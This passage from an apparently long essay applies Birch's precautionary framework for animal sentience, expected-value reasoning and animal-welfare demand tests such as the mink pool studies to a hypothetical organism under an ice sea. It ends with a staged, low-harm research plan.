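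It is surprising that telling shades of red apart was worth six extra lives to participants. Few philosophers would give this ability so much weight, and a cheap colour sensor has it. Participants may have taken it as a sign of a richer inner life. In the first experiment, a pair of features that included staying in the cold for sweeter berries, a trade-off, had less effect than a pair that included telling reds apart. Only 50 people took part, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Both species in the trade-off comparison also had moods and disliked the cold, so participants already had reason to think that either could suffer.

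The study provides only limited evidence about the ice-sea organism. In the second experiment, participants rated the aliens' consciousness at about 72 out of 100 on average, so they were mostly comparing beings they already thought were conscious. Nobody asked them whether something that merely backs away from heat feels anything.

The participants' judgements can show which findings persuade people and which creatures people are likely to neglect. They can't show that the markers are good evidence of feeling, because the participants knew nothing about the aliens' experiences beyond the descriptions they were given. They also can't show that people are right to value what they do. In an additional experiment, Mazor and colleagues told 251 people that aliens with red, yellow and green blood were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way. Most people saved the green-blooded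 group, which had one more member than the others. But of the 33 who chose one of the two smaller groups, 29 saved the red-blooded aliens.

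## What does precaution require when the evidence is this thin?

The ice-sea organism falls into the lowest grade under the eight criteria, so its sentience counts as unknown. The operators of the warm probes must still decide whether to switch them off, and the warming will continue if they wait for better evidence. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with fish, crabs and insects, and their scientific advisers often appeal to a precautionary principle.

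### A low bar and a duty to act

In 1992 the United Nations adopted the principle that, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Birch (2017) adapted this for animals in *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle*, arguing that when animals face serious harm to their welfare, uncertainty about whether they are sentient is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it.

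That doesn't tell lawmakers which animals to protect, so Birch adds two rules. The first, BAR, sets a deliberately low bar for the evidence. Lawmakers should treat every animal in an order as sentient if a sound experiment has found at least one credible marker of sentience in at least one species of that order. An order is a fairly broad biological group, such as the octopuses (about 300 species) or the decapods (crabs, lobsters and their relatives). The second rule, ACT, requires the law to protect all animals that clear the bar. Lawmakers should then look for the most cost-effective way to prevent the suffering, without asking whether preventing it is worth it compared with their other goals.

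Birch still expects the experiments to meet normal scientific standards, but he would let lawmakers conclude more from them, because waiting for further experiments can take decades. Researchers have tested only a handful of the 15,000 or so species of decapod, and even one good experiment is hard to do. He thinks the shock experiments on hermit crabs were enough to justify protecting the whole order.

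Mallatt (2017), in *Shoring up the precautionary BAR*, asks for a second marker, and the history of crab research shows why. In 2005 an expert panel advised the European Union to protect decapods used in research, mainly because of early experiments with morphine. Later work called those experiments into question. By then there was better evidence from hermit crabs, but the EU had already dropped decapods from its 2010 directive after fierce opposition from biomedical researchers. It had not reconsidered by 2017.

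Birch's reply to his commentators, *Refining the precautionary framework* (2017), lets lawmakers pay for urgent research instead of immediately protecting an order of animals that has shown only one marker of sentience. They must review the case soon afterwards, and should presume in favour of protection if there is no new evidence either way. This seems better than the original rule because a single experiment can be wrong, and the review stops lawmakers from using a lack of further experiments as a permanent excuse for doing nothing.

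The organism comes close to meeting Birch's 2017 standard. Birch counts both trade-offs and learned avoidance as credible markers of sentience, and the organism seems to show both, though nobody has confirmed either in a controlled experiment.

In *Anecdotes can be evidence too*, Browning (2017) argues that reliable observations should count even without an experiment. She thinks octopuses could have had legal protection much sooner if lawmakers had accepted such observations. Birch replies that in disputes over legislation, each side suspects the other's witnesses of seeing what they want to see, so both need a standard that neither can dispute. That is a good reason for strictness in making laws, but a weaker one for a research team deciding how to behave under the ice. The team has no opponents to convince, so Browning's standard seems more suitable for it.

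A second obstacle would remain even after good experiments. For Birch, a marker is credible if it shows that a central nervous system combines information about harm with information about other things the animal needs. Vance Tartar, a biologist who studied the single-celled *Stentor*, noticed that recently fed cells tolerated irritation longer than unfed ones, which looks a little like a trade-off. Birch asks what we should do if sound experiments found several markers in these cells. We could remove the markers from the list, because a creature without nerves has them, or give *Stentor* some legal protection. He isn't sure which he would choose. Observers of a newly encountered organism would face the same choice if it turned out to have no nerves.

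### Why not presume sentience?

Birch gives two reasons why it would be extreme, though simpler, to assume that every animal is sentient until somebody proves otherwise. Under that assumption, research would hardly affect which animals the law protected, because it is difficult to see how an experiment could prove that an animal feels nothing. The law would also have to cover nematode worms and fruit flies, on which a great deal of medical research depends.

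Leadbeater, an independent researcher, objects that this is still human-centred, and would require strong evidence from anyone who wants to exclude an animal. Birch answers that there are no clear standards for evidence of non-sentience. Birch adds that if a lack of markers counts as such evidence, Leadbeater's proposal is almost the same as his own. He also doubts that a universal presumption of sentience would achieve much by itself. The EU's Lisbon Treaty describes animals in general as sentient beings, yet European laws protect only some of them. Stauffer, who studies fish, agrees with Birch that the presumption is extreme.

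The presumption would hinder medical research, but that doesn't show it is mistaken. A better objection is that nothing could overturn it. Schwitzgebel and Pober's presumption of consciousness can be overturned, but their main argument for it doesn't cover the organism.

### An animal that belongs to no order

When Birch extends a finding from one octopus to all octopuses, he relies on biologists who have already worked out which animals are octopuses. Nobody has assigned the ice-sea organism to a taxonomic order, so if an experiment showed a genuine trade-off in one individual, observers wouldn't know whether to extend the result to a few creatures exactly like it or to most of the life in that sea.

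Mallatt and Stauffer criticise the use of orders even for familiar animals. Orders are partly a matter of convention, and many biologists now prefer to classify animals by branches of the evolutionary tree, which can be of any size. Birch accepts this but keeps the order because it is a convenient, fairly large group. In his revised version, lawmakers may also use the tree. If two orders meet the standard of evidence, and their positions on the tree make it likely that a third is sentient too, lawmakers should protect the third without waiting for an experiment. Fischer and colleagues note that recommendations based on a few species often apply in practice to a whole class, such as all mammals, partly because this keeps the law simple.

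All of these methods depend on knowing how the tested animal is related to others. Without that knowledge, observers could only group creatures by what they can see, and resemblance can mislead, as the viceroy's wings show. Birch's reasons still offer some guidance on where to draw a boundary, though it would be provisional. He prefers a broad group because testing every species would cause endless delay, which supports covering every creature that observers can't tell apart from the one they tested. But he refuses to extend a finding about crabs to krill because they are too distantly related, so covering the entire sea would go too far.

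The number of animals at risk matters too. Birch reserves precautionary reasoning for seriously bad outcomes, and he argues that animal suffering qualifies because people catch between one and three trillion wild fish a year. A few probes might hurt a few dozen organisms, which would be bad for them, but Birch's argument would apply much more clearly to a plan to heat the whole sea.

### Candidates and investigation priorities

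The framework in Birch's 2024 book sorts systems by the evidence about them, regardless of their taxonomic order or even whether they are animals. For a system to be a sentience candidate, the evidence must imply a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore in decisions affecting the system. The evidence must also be rich enough for people to identify what might harm the system's welfare and to design and assess precautions. A system that falls short is still an investigation priority if further research could plausibly make it a candidate and humans already affect it in ways that might call for precautions if it were one.

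Birch builds the framework on a duty he thinks every reasonable ethical view can accept. At least, we should not cause gratuitous suffering to sentient beings, whether on purpose or through recklessness or negligence. Suffering is gratuitous if nobody could defend the activity that causes it, or if people fail to take proportionate precautions. A cook who boils a crab alive is negligent if he hasn't found out whether it might feel pain, and reckless if he knows the evidence and ignores it. The duty still applies if he sincerely believes that crabs feel nothing.

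A proportionate precaution does enough to reduce the risk without going further than the risk justifies. Birch breaks this down into four tests, which we can apply to a ban on warm probes:

- **Permissibility in principle:** is a ban the kind of measure that a society may impose at all?
- **Adequacy:** would it reduce the risk of suffering enough?
- **Reasonable necessity:** would something less drastic work, such as a limit on the temperature?
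- **Consistency:** does it fit with how people respond to similar risks elsewhere?

Precaution may require no action. If researchers found good evidence that dust mites are sentient, for example, people might decide that no practical way of helping them was proportionate.

Birch wants panels of ordinary citizens, ideally with at least 150 members each, to judge which precautions are proportionate, and elected representatives to decide whether to adopt the panels' recommendations. Experts would explain the evidence but not make that judgement, because they may build their own values into their advice without anyone noticing. He thinks this happened in March 2020, when scientists advised the British government to close schools. They were implicitly judging that the harm to children mattered less than the harm from overcrowded hospitals. They may have been right, but no democratic process had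 examined this value judgement.

In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) doubt that the panels would work as intended. A group of 150 can't easily hold a discussion, most members would need a long time to learn the science, and whoever chose the options would have a great deal of power. They also expect panels of humans to favour humans. Birch would have animal welfare experts represent the animals' interests, which is reasonable for crabs, but nobody is yet an expert on what is good for the ice-sea organism.

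### Which category does the organism fall into?

To decide which possibilities are realistic, Birch lists five positions on sentience that have enough evidence behind them to influence policy. The narrowest is that sentience requires brain mechanisms found only in primates. The broadest is that a midbrain, or another brain structure that does a similar job, is enough. One region of an insect's brain may do that job. Single cells and tissues without nerves don't qualify under any of the five positions.

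The organism would also fall outside the list if researchers knew that it had nothing like a midbrain. They don't know this, so it belongs with the systems for which there is almost no evidence either way. Birch keeps these out of the candidate category because people can't design sensible precautions when they have no idea what might help. The organism is therefore best described as an investigation priority. Humans are already warming it, and experiments on how it learns and makes trade-offs could plausibly strengthen the case that it is sentient.

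Birch's reason for withholding precautions is less convincing here than for most poorly understood creatures. Observers don't know what the organism needs in general, but they know that it moves away from warm probes, and they could switch the probes off. They therefore know enough to identify a precaution against this one risk, but they don't have enough evidence that the organism feels anything.

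Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that some investigation priorities might be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied. Birch partly addresses this worry by proposing that companies should need a licence to farm either kind of animal, follow a code of good practice, and pay for research where necessary. Explorers could work under a similar licence, which would give the organism some protection while its category remained in doubt.

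### Weighing the harm by its probability

Another approach is to multiply each possible harm by its probability instead of using categories. In *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, Ng thinks this is the best justification for precaution. If a measure requires little or no sacrifice from us, we should adopt it even for species that have only a small chance of being sentient.

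Suppose that protecting the ice-sea organism costs 10 units, in lost research and extra equipment, and prevents all the harm that the probes would do. If the organism is sentient, that harm amounts to 1,000 units. If *p* is the probability that it is sentient, the expected harm is 1,000 × *p*, so protection pays whenever

1,000 × *p* > 10, or *p* > 1/100.

The probability threshold for a precaution is its burden divided by the harm it would prevent, so different precautions have different thresholds. If the harm is 1,000 units, a precaution with a burden of 1 unit is justified above a probability of 1 in 1,000, and one with a burden of 500 units only above 1 in 2. This is a good reason not to look for a single probability at which an entity begins to deserve protection.

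Nobody can say what *p* is. Someone who thinks sentience requires a brain much like ours might put it at 0.001. Someone more impressed by the organism's memory of warm places might say 0.3. At 0.001 the expected harm is 1 unit, so giving up 10 units to prevent it is a waste. At 0.3 the expected harm is 300 units, and refusing to give up 10 looks callous. A reasonable person might defend either estimate, but the two lead to opposite decisions.

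Worst-case reasoning does not use *p*. The worst outcome with protection is a loss of 10, and the worst without it is a loss of 1,000, so by this reasoning we should protect the organism at either probability. The same reasoning implies that we should protect it even if the probability were one in a trillion, or if protection meant a loss of 999, which few people would accept.

| Approach | If *p* is 0.001 | If *p* is 0.3 |
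|---|---|---|
| **Expected value** | Keep the probes on | Protect the organism |
| **Worst case** | Protect the organism | Protect the organism |
| **Birch's 2017 rules** | No legal protection until a sound experiment finds a marker | The same |
| **Birch's 2024 framework** | Investigate, if research could plausibly make it a candidate | Debate precautions if the evidence makes it a candidate; otherwise investigate |

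Birch's rules don't use *p* directly, which is an advantage when nobody knows it. They depend on what experiments have shown, and people with very different estimates of *p* can agree about that. The disadvantage is that the 2017 rules don't take into account how large the harm might be.

Although the two estimates give opposite verdicts, a person torn between them can still use expected value by averaging them. Suppose you are 95% confident in the low estimate and 5% confident in the high one. Your overall probability is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 0.016, which is high enough for protection to have the higher expected value. This remains true as long as you give the high estimate a little more than a 3% chance of being right. So someone who wants to leave the probes on needs to be very confident that the high estimate is wrong, and thin evidence makes that confidence hard to justify.

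With the same numbers, investigation can be worthwhile. Suppose the two estimates seem equally likely, and a harmless study would reveal which is right at a loss of 1 unit. Protecting the organism without the study means a loss of 10. After the study, we would be equally likely to lose 10 by protecting the organism or to leave the probes on with an expected harm of 1, so the average total loss, including the study, is 6.5.

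But this assumes that no harm occurs during the study. If the 1,000 units of harm would be spread evenly over ten years and the study takes one year, leaving the probes on during the study has an expected harm of about 15 units, while switching them off loses only 1. An investigation priority should therefore often get protection during the study when little is lost by providing it, which Birch's 2024 definitions permit but don't require.

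All of this depends on the figure of 1,000, which is as much a guess as the probability. If warmth were only slightly unpleasant to the organism and the harm were 20 units, protection would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 1 in 2. Birch doubts that anyone can measure a crab's suffering and a human's benefit in the same units, and worries that arguments about how to do it would delay action forever. He is sympathetic to Ng's idea that precaution produces the most welfare in the long run, but he thinks simple rules are a better way to achieve that. That seems right for laws, but for a single decision about a probe, we can at least use rough numbers to see which guesses would have to change for the decision to change.

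### Is a low threshold justified?

Jeff Sebo argues in *The Moral Circle* (2025), which Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong review, that even a fairly small chance that a being matters morally should give it some weight in our decisions. He starts from the claim that all mainstream ethical theories tell us to reduce harm. If we wrongly decide that a being doesn't matter, we may do it terrible harm, and he thinks this mistake will often be worse than wrongly deciding that it does.

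Sebo considers two ways of giving it weight. On the expected weight view, we multiply the harm by its probability, as in the example above. On the precautionary view, if a harm might occur, we should act as if it will. He doesn't choose between them, but one of his chapters is called "If You Might Matter, We Should Assume You Do". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that he means this literally, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm is too small to treat as a certainty. Some possible harms also exclude one another. An animal can't both die now and suffer later, so we can't act as if both will happen.

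They also ask what the word "precaution" adds to expected value. Expected value already justifies paying 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Precaution differs only if it sometimes requires us to pay more than the expected loss, such as 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500. They can't tell whether Birch wants this stronger kind of precaution. His most powerful example doesn't need it, because even a small chance that Kate Bainbridge was conscious would have outweighed the downsides of sedating her.

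The expected weight view seems the more defensible of Sebo's two options. It supports a low threshold for measures that sacrifice little, including switching off a probe, without requiring anyone to act as if every unlikely harm were certain.

### The costs of being wrong

Birch thinks that wrongly denying sentience is usually the worse mistake. People who believe a being feels nothing tend to treat it terribly. Protecting something that feels nothing wastes time and money, but these losses are usually smaller and easier to control.

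Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that we can't know which mistake tends to be worse until we know which beings are sentient and how much they feel, which is what is in dispute. They imagine a runaway trolley that will hit either your neighbour or a colony of ten million ants. Most people would think it cautious to save the neighbour, but someone mainly worried about harming ants might think it cautious to save the colony, so a call for caution doesn't settle which mistake to avoid.

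Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong also think that Birch pays too little attention to liberty. John Stuart Mill held that society may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others, and he didn't want speculative harms to count. Someone cautious about harm would say that explorers should stop unless they can show that their probes are harmless, while someone cautious about restricting freedom would let them continue until there is enough reason to believe that the probes hurt something. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong see no reason why either kind of caution should always take priority.

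British scientists raised more practical objections in 2009, when they opposed the plan to protect decapods in European research. They argued that the paperwork would do nothing for animals that scientists already treated well. Birch replies that this would be an argument against regulating any animal research, and hardly anyone thinks we should simply trust people to treat sentient animals well. The scientists also feared that research would move abroad. Birch thinks this could be a reason to simplify the rules, but not to leave the animals unprotected.

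The objection Birch takes most seriously concerns incentives. Researchers sometimes replace fish with crabs in safety tests, which may be an improvement if fish suffer more. If using crabs involves just as much paperwork, researchers may go back to fish. Birch proposes protecting both but making tests on crabs easier to approve. This is sensible, though it requires some idea of which animal suffers more. If explorers studying the entities under the ice switched from warm probes to bright lights or loud sounds, nobody could say whether they had made things better.

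Birch's comparison of the two mistakes seems right for the organism in one respect. If explorers switch the probes off and later learn that it feels nothing, they can switch them on again, having lost some time. If they leave the probes on and learn that warmth is agony to it, they can't undo the pain. The two mistakes would be much closer in seriousness if the precaution were also irreversible, for example because it meant abandoning people who needed rescue from under the ice.

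### When remote possibilities outweigh everything else

Expected-value reasoning can lead to alarming conclusions when the numbers are large. There are about 10^19 insects. If each has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, insects together have more than a thousand times the capacity of all humans. Even if there is only a 10% chance that this is true, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong calculate that a panel representing everyone in proportion would have about a hundred members speaking for insects for every one speaking for humans.

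Microbes make the problem worse. Suppose that cleaning a drill kills a trillion of them, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that microbes are sentient and that each death is a loss of 1,000 units. The expected loss is a million units, so cleaning the drill would seem a thousand times worse than doing something certain to cause a dog 1,000 units of harm, even though the cleaning almost certainly hurts nothing.

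Sebo accepts much of this reasoning in principle but says he may ignore the microbes in his own body in many cases. He gives practical reasons for continuing to look after humans, including our special relationships and our limited knowledge of how to help other beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that he is softening his conclusions more than his principles allow. One of them is tempted to give up humanity's usual priority, while the other would rather reject any principle that requires this.

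Reber, in *What if all animals are sentient?*, holds that all animals are sentient, and traces consciousness back to single cells. If he is right, asking which animals are sentient no longer helps us decide which to protect. He would instead weigh the benefit of protecting each species against the burden on humans. Birch replies that universal sentience sounds like good news for animals but soon leads to despair, because if your immune system kills billions of sentient bacteria every day, there seems little reason to worry about fishing. This explains why policy needs a standard of evidence, though it doesn't show that Reber is wrong about bacteria. Reber's theory wouldn't settle the organism's status, because nobody knows whether it is made of cells.

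Birch keeps possibilities without positive evidence out of policy debates, since there are too many of them and they would support too many different policies. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find this boundary hard to justify. Some scientists claim to have evidence of sentience in plants, which Birch dismisses as speculation, but he takes seriously the disputed theory that a midbrain is enough for sentience.

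The exact boundary may be hard to defend, but there is a good reason to have one. Without evidence about what microbes feel, we have little reason to think cleaning the drill is more likely to end a trillion pleasant lives than a trillion miserable ones, so these remote possibilities largely cancel out. We do have some evidence about the ice-sea organism. It withdraws from warmth, so if it feels anything when a probe warms it, the feeling is more likely to be bad than good. This gives it a stronger claim to precaution than the microbes have, even if it is unlikely to be sentient.

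Another way to keep sheer numbers from dominating our decisions is to limit what we owe sentient beings. In a more recent article, Birch argues that insects deserve direct moral concern but have no right not to be harmed when harming them is necessary for health or agriculture. Pepper criticises this view in *In Defence of Robust Rights for All Sentient Creatures* (2026). If Birch is right, some harmful research might be permissible even if the organism were proved sentient, provided the research was necessary.

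### Does precaution give clear advice?

Critics have long complained that the precautionary principle forbids whatever it recommends, because precautions carry risks too. Klein gives the example of experiments on decapods, which the principle forbids because decapods might be sentient, but also recommends because the experiments might help to cure cancer.

Birch replies that there isn't one precautionary principle for every risk. His concerns animal welfare, and it gives decapods legal protection without banning research on them. He also follows the philosopher Daniel Steel, who requires a precaution to be consistent with the principle behind it and to minimise side effects. This answers the objection as long as the measures are moderate. But if the only way to protect the organism were to give up a promising medicine, two reasonable precautions would conflict, and people would have to weigh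 one against the other.

Klein (2017), in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, also argues that precaution should be proportionate to each case, but laws have to be general, so they will probably be cruder than we would like. Klein suggests filling the gap by looking at the ethics of studying looted artefacts. A scholar who is offered a looted vase may be legally free to study it and still have to ask whether studying it is right. Similarly, no law mentions the ice-sea organism, so its treatment will depend mostly on what researchers commit themselves to before they go under the ice.

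Stauffer questions the evidence that triggers precaution. An animal that gives itself painkillers might be addicted, and one that avoids a place might dislike it without being in pain. Birch suggests counting drug-taking as evidence only when the animal is injured. Still, a marker only has to be good enough to justify a precaution. Stauffer's point about avoidance is stronger for the organism than for a crab, because observers have almost nothing else to go on. But if the organism consciously dislikes warmth, it is sentient even if it isn't in pain.

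In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, a 2025 summary of his book, Birch argued that decision-makers have repeatedly neglected serious risks because they were too confident that a being felt nothing. Some commentators asked for more detail, while others thought he had compromised too much.

In *The varieties of precaution* (2026), Żuradzki asks Birch to justify more carefully, for each kind of case, why avoiding wrongful denials of sentience should come first. He also points out that different kinds of risk aversion lead to different policies. The ice-sea example supports him, because a person who cares about average results and a person who cares about the worst result can agree on every fact about the organism but disagree about the probe. Both are cautious, so caution alone doesn't determine what to do.

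In *Animal ethics and the lowest common denominator* (2026), the legal scholar John Adenitire worries that Birch's search for policies acceptable to people with deeply different ethical views may give animals only the minimum that all of them can support. That minimum could fall even further if one of those views is that animals have no moral status.

Birch acknowledges that his principles are thin, and that many people will feel they should do more. He defends the principles on the grounds that a society has to act together despite its disagreements. That is fair when a government is regulating millions of people, but a small expedition doesn't need everyone's agreement to hold itself to a higher standard. If its members think there is even a 1 in 50 chance that warmth hurts the organism, and they accept the example's figures for what is at stake, they have enough reason to switch off the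 probes.

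## How should we treat and study an entity whose needs we cannot read?

Switching off the probes would protect the ice-sea organism from warmth, but it would still be exposed to the explorers' lamps, drill and noisy pumps. Suppose the explorers decide that the organism matters morally for its own sake. Singer writes in Nautilus that if there is something it is like to be another being, we should avoid harming it and, within reason, make its life go as well as possible. When we have only reasonable grounds to think a being can suffer, he would give its interests equal consideration, discounted for the uncertainty. But nobody can follow this advice without knowing the being's interests. People already know most of what is good and bad for a dog, while the explorers' only clue about the organism is that it moves away from warm probes.

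### What moral status leaves open

The explorers can't assume that whatever the organism ignores is harmless to it. Humans don't back away from X-rays, because they can't sense them. An animal from a dark sea might likewise not react to a lamp that was damaging its tissues. It might also suffer from the lack of something, such as contact with others, and using probes and lamps carefully wouldn't fix that.

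Approach is as hard to interpret as withdrawal. If the organisms gathered around the lamp, that would not show that they liked it or that we should leave it on. People have long assumed that moths gather at lamps because they like them. A review, *The impact of artificial light at night on nocturnal insects*, describes many flying insects as attracted to lamps and lists several explanations, including that they steer by the lamp as they would by the moon. In *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) tracked insects in three dimensions and found that they turn their backs to the light, which makes them fly across its direction rather than steer directly towards it. An insect can therefore spend the night at a lamp without having sought it out, and the organisms might gather at one for a reason that reveals equally little about their needs.

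The explorers may not even know how many individuals they are dealing with. They see separate bodies exchanging pulses. The bodies could be animals signalling to one another, or parts of one animal that coordinates itself by pulses as our bodies do by nerves. Suppose there are twelve bodies and the explorers move one to a tank. They have either captured one animal and perhaps deprived eleven others of a companion, or cut off a twelfth of a single animal.

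Behaviour may not show whether the bodies are separate individuals or parts of one. If one body found food and the others then went to the same spot, they might have received a message or they might share a memory. A body that stopped feeding when the explorers blocked its pulses might be lonely, or it might be unable to function alone, like a severed hand. Biologists could settle whether the bodies were separate individuals and still not know how many subjects of experience there were, since the eye clusters of a single jellyfish can learn separately.

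### How researchers ask animals what they want

Animal welfare scientists can't ask animals what they need, so they let the animals choose. In a preference test, an animal has access to two or more places and researchers record where it goes. This shows which option it prefers but not how strongly. Someone who always picks tea over coffee, for example, might be content with either. Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by making the animal work for its preferred option. *Behavioral Methods for Severity Assessment* explains that this work may be pressing a lever or getting past an obstacle, and that the same method can measure how hard an animal will work to avoid something.

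A well-known example concerns mink on fur farms, which live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Critics say that the cages frustrate the mink, while defenders point out that the animals are healthy and breed well. Georgia Mason, Jonathan Cooper and Catherine Clarebrough tested whether the mink were frustrated in *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, the manuscript of a paper they published in 2001. They gave each of eight male and eight female mink a farm cage connected to seven compartments. One led to a pool of water 20 centimetres deep. Five held a raised platform, a nest of hay, toys, a tunnel, and unfamiliar objects such as traffic cones, respectively. The seventh was empty, in case the mink simply wanted more space. The researchers then weighted the entrance doors with up to 1.25 kilograms, keeping each weight for a week.

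The pool came top on all four of their measures of value. According to Science News, the mink pushed 17% more weight in total to reach it than to reach the hay, their second choice. Another of the measures was elasticity, which economists use to describe how strongly demand responds to price. If visits change from Q₁ to Q₂ when the price changes from P₁ to P₂, then

elasticity = log(Q₂/Q₁) / log(P₂/P₁)

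Suppose an animal visits each of two compartments 20 times a day, and researchers double the weight of both doors. If visits then fall to 18 for the first compartment and 5 for the second, the elasticities are about −0.15 and −2, so the animal is treating the first as a necessity and the second as a luxury.

Mason and her colleagues also blocked access to some of the resources for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the urine of fourteen mink. Cortisol rose by 50% when the mink had no food and by 34% when they had no pool, but it didn't rise when they lost the hay or the empty compartment.

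The effort an animal makes to reach something means little without a comparison. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, describes a test by the same group with doors of up to 3 kilograms. Food had its own compartment, so the group could compare the effort animals made to reach food with the effort they made to reach other things.

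| What was behind the door | Heaviest door the mink pushed, on average |
|---|---|
| Food | 2.06 kg |
| Pool | 2.00 kg |
| Tunnel | 1.31 kg |
| Toys | 1.28 kg |

Farmed mink had been bred in captivity for more than seventy generations, and the ones tested had no earlier experience of open water. They still worked about as hard for access to a pool as for food, which nobody would have guessed from how healthy they looked.

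### Where the tests can mislead

Watching how mink spend their time would also have given the wrong answer, because an animal may badly need something it uses only briefly. In one study the review describes, young mink with a pool in a large enclosure spent only about nine minutes a day in it or at its edge.

Counting visits can also mislead, because mink facing a heavier door came less often but stayed longer. Researchers can avoid this by fixing how much the animal gets each time it does the required work. In *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, mice had ten seconds to drink each time, however much work was required. When other researchers gave mink two minutes each time, the mink worked as hard for a running wheel as for water.

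It is also hard to tell what an animal is working to get. Mason and her colleagues concluded that caged mink miss swimming. The later review suggests that mink value water more as something to explore, since they don't swim every day and they use it more when it partly freezes. A plain, deep tank might therefore let them swim without giving them what they want. Hormones don't resolve the question either. Cortisol rose when the mink had no access to the pool, but so did their activity, so part of the rise might reflect the energy they were using, though frustration could explain the activity too.

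All these tests assume that what an animal works for is good for it. People pay heavily for cigarettes, so the assumption can fail even in a species we understand well. The tests also assume that the animal knows what it can get by working, which is why the mink had a chance to explore the compartments before researchers weighted the doors.

Mason and her colleagues took the choices of mink as a guide to their welfare because pleasure plays a large part in motivating choice. That assumption is reasonable for a mammal, but a robot vacuum cleaner might also climb a steep ramp to recharge, presumably without feeling anything. A demand test on the organism would show what probably matters to it if it feels anything. That is still worth knowing, because explorers who treat the organism as if it might have feelings have to decide what to provide for it.

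The explorers already have one rough demand test, since the organism crosses a warm zone for rich food. But using warmth as the obstacle risks hurting it to find out what it likes. A current to swim against would be gentler. Suppose it would swim against a current of 20 centimetres a second for food, 18 to reach a place where it could receive the others' pulses, and 3 to reach an empty space. The explorers would then have a strong reason never to keep one alone in a tank. But if it made no effort to reach darkness or cold, they shouldn't conclude that it could do without them. It has never been short of either, so it may have no way of seeking them.

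### The research dilemma

Choice tests don't show what the organism is made of or how its parts work. Dissection would be the most direct way to find out, but it is also the act most likely to wrong the organism. Unlike Trembley's polyps, which survived being cut in half, the organism would die.

The dilemma is partly circular, because killing one would be easier to defend if it felt nothing, but the explorers want to cut it open to find out whether it does. Block's argument about Commander Data also gives them reason to doubt that cutting it open would tell them. Even if it would, Singer's students wouldn't have let scientists cut up E.T. to learn more.

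The explorers can at least put off the choice, because gentler studies might make it unnecessary. Suppose that taking a sample would certainly answer their question at a moral cost of 100 units, while a period of watching would cost 1 unit and have a 30% chance of answering it. If they watch first and take a sample only if they have to, the expected cost is 1 + 0.7 × 100, or 71. In general, if the gentle study costs *a* and has a probability *p* of giving the answer, and the harsh one costs *b*, it pays to start with the gentle one whenever

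*a* < *p* × *b*.

Here the gentle study is worth trying first if it does less than 30 units of harm. This reasoning only determines the order of the studies. If the answer isn't worth 100 units of harm, the explorers should stop after watching and accept the uncertainty.

A sensible order for the organism would run from watching to sampling, with a condition to meet before each step.

| Step | What it could reveal | Condition for taking it |
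|---|---|---|
| **Watching** | Ordinary behaviour, and who stays near whom | The organisms behave much the same with the equipment running as with it silent |
| **Choice tests** | What they seek and avoid, and how strongly | They can leave at any time and keep everything they had before |
| **Non-invasive measurement** | Chemicals they release, electrical activity, perhaps their internal structure | They don't avoid the measurement when they have the choice |
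| **Sampling** | Chemistry, tissues, anything like nerves | Gentler methods can't answer the question, the answer would change how people treat them, and there is evidence that they recover from small injuries |

Watching comes first because the explorers need to know how the organisms normally move, feed and signal before they can tell whether a test has disturbed them. They could leave behind a recorder that gives out no light or heat for several months before trying anything else.

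Answering the organisms' pulses belongs with the choice tests rather than with watching, because a copied pulse might be an alarm or a threat. Playing it quietly in one place would be safer, since any organism that disliked it could go elsewhere.

The explorers could follow the mink researchers, who collected urine instead of drawing blood. They could compare water in which an organism had been resting with water from one that had just met a sudden current. Without knowing the organism's chemistry, they couldn't say which substance indicated stress, but they might find one that appeared whenever it avoided something. Imaging its insides with sound would be more informative but more intrusive. The condition in the table doesn't fully protect the organism, because it may not sense everything that harms it, so the explorers should begin with sounds no stronger than those already in its sea.

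Sampling should start with anything the organisms shed and with any that have died naturally, provided the others take no interest in the body. The explorers might learn most of what they wanted from one well-preserved corpse. Before taking tissue from a living organism, they should have some idea whether its neighbours are separate individuals or parts of the same one. Killing one deliberately would need much stronger grounds than curiosity, such as a disease that threatened all of them and that nobody could identify any other way.

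### Reversible acts and the cost of waiting

The explorers have good reason to prefer acts they can undo. They don't know what counts as harm to the organism, so they will probably make mistakes, and they can end a reversible mistake once they notice it. Reversible acts also leave later researchers, who may know more, with the same choices.

But an act can have lasting effects on the organisms even when the explorers can easily stop it. They can switch off a warm probe in a second, yet the organism goes on avoiding the place. Giving an animal something and then taking it away can also do lasting harm. The European review describes mink that grew up with a small bowl of water and then lost it for four months. They made more repetitive movements, such as pacing, and showed more signs of chewing their own fur than mink that had never had a bowl. The reviewers take this as a sign that losing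 water can be worse for mink than never having it. If the explorers feed the organisms every day for a year and then go home, the organisms might end up worse off than before the explorers arrived. The explorers should therefore judge whether an act is reversible by whether the organisms' behaviour returns to its baseline.

Given these arguments for going slowly, the explorers could reasonably seal the hole and never come back if the organisms were otherwise safe and nobody else was likely to come. But if they had already disturbed the sea, leaving would not undo the damage, and they might need further study to learn how to repair it. Less scrupulous people may also arrive. Persson's *A Philosophical Outlook on Potential Conflicts* examines possible conflicts between protecting other worlds, searching them for life and using them commercially. A mining company would find it easier to dismiss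 the organisms' interests if nobody had studied them.

Delay counts as a harm in the formula above. If watching for another decade would leave the organisms exposed to some danger, that raises *a*, and at some point waiting stops being the gentle option. The explorers could guard against waiting forever by setting a date for each review and saying beforehand what evidence would let them take the next step. They should be equally ready to decide at a review that it isn't worth taking.

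### Whom do the existing rules protect?

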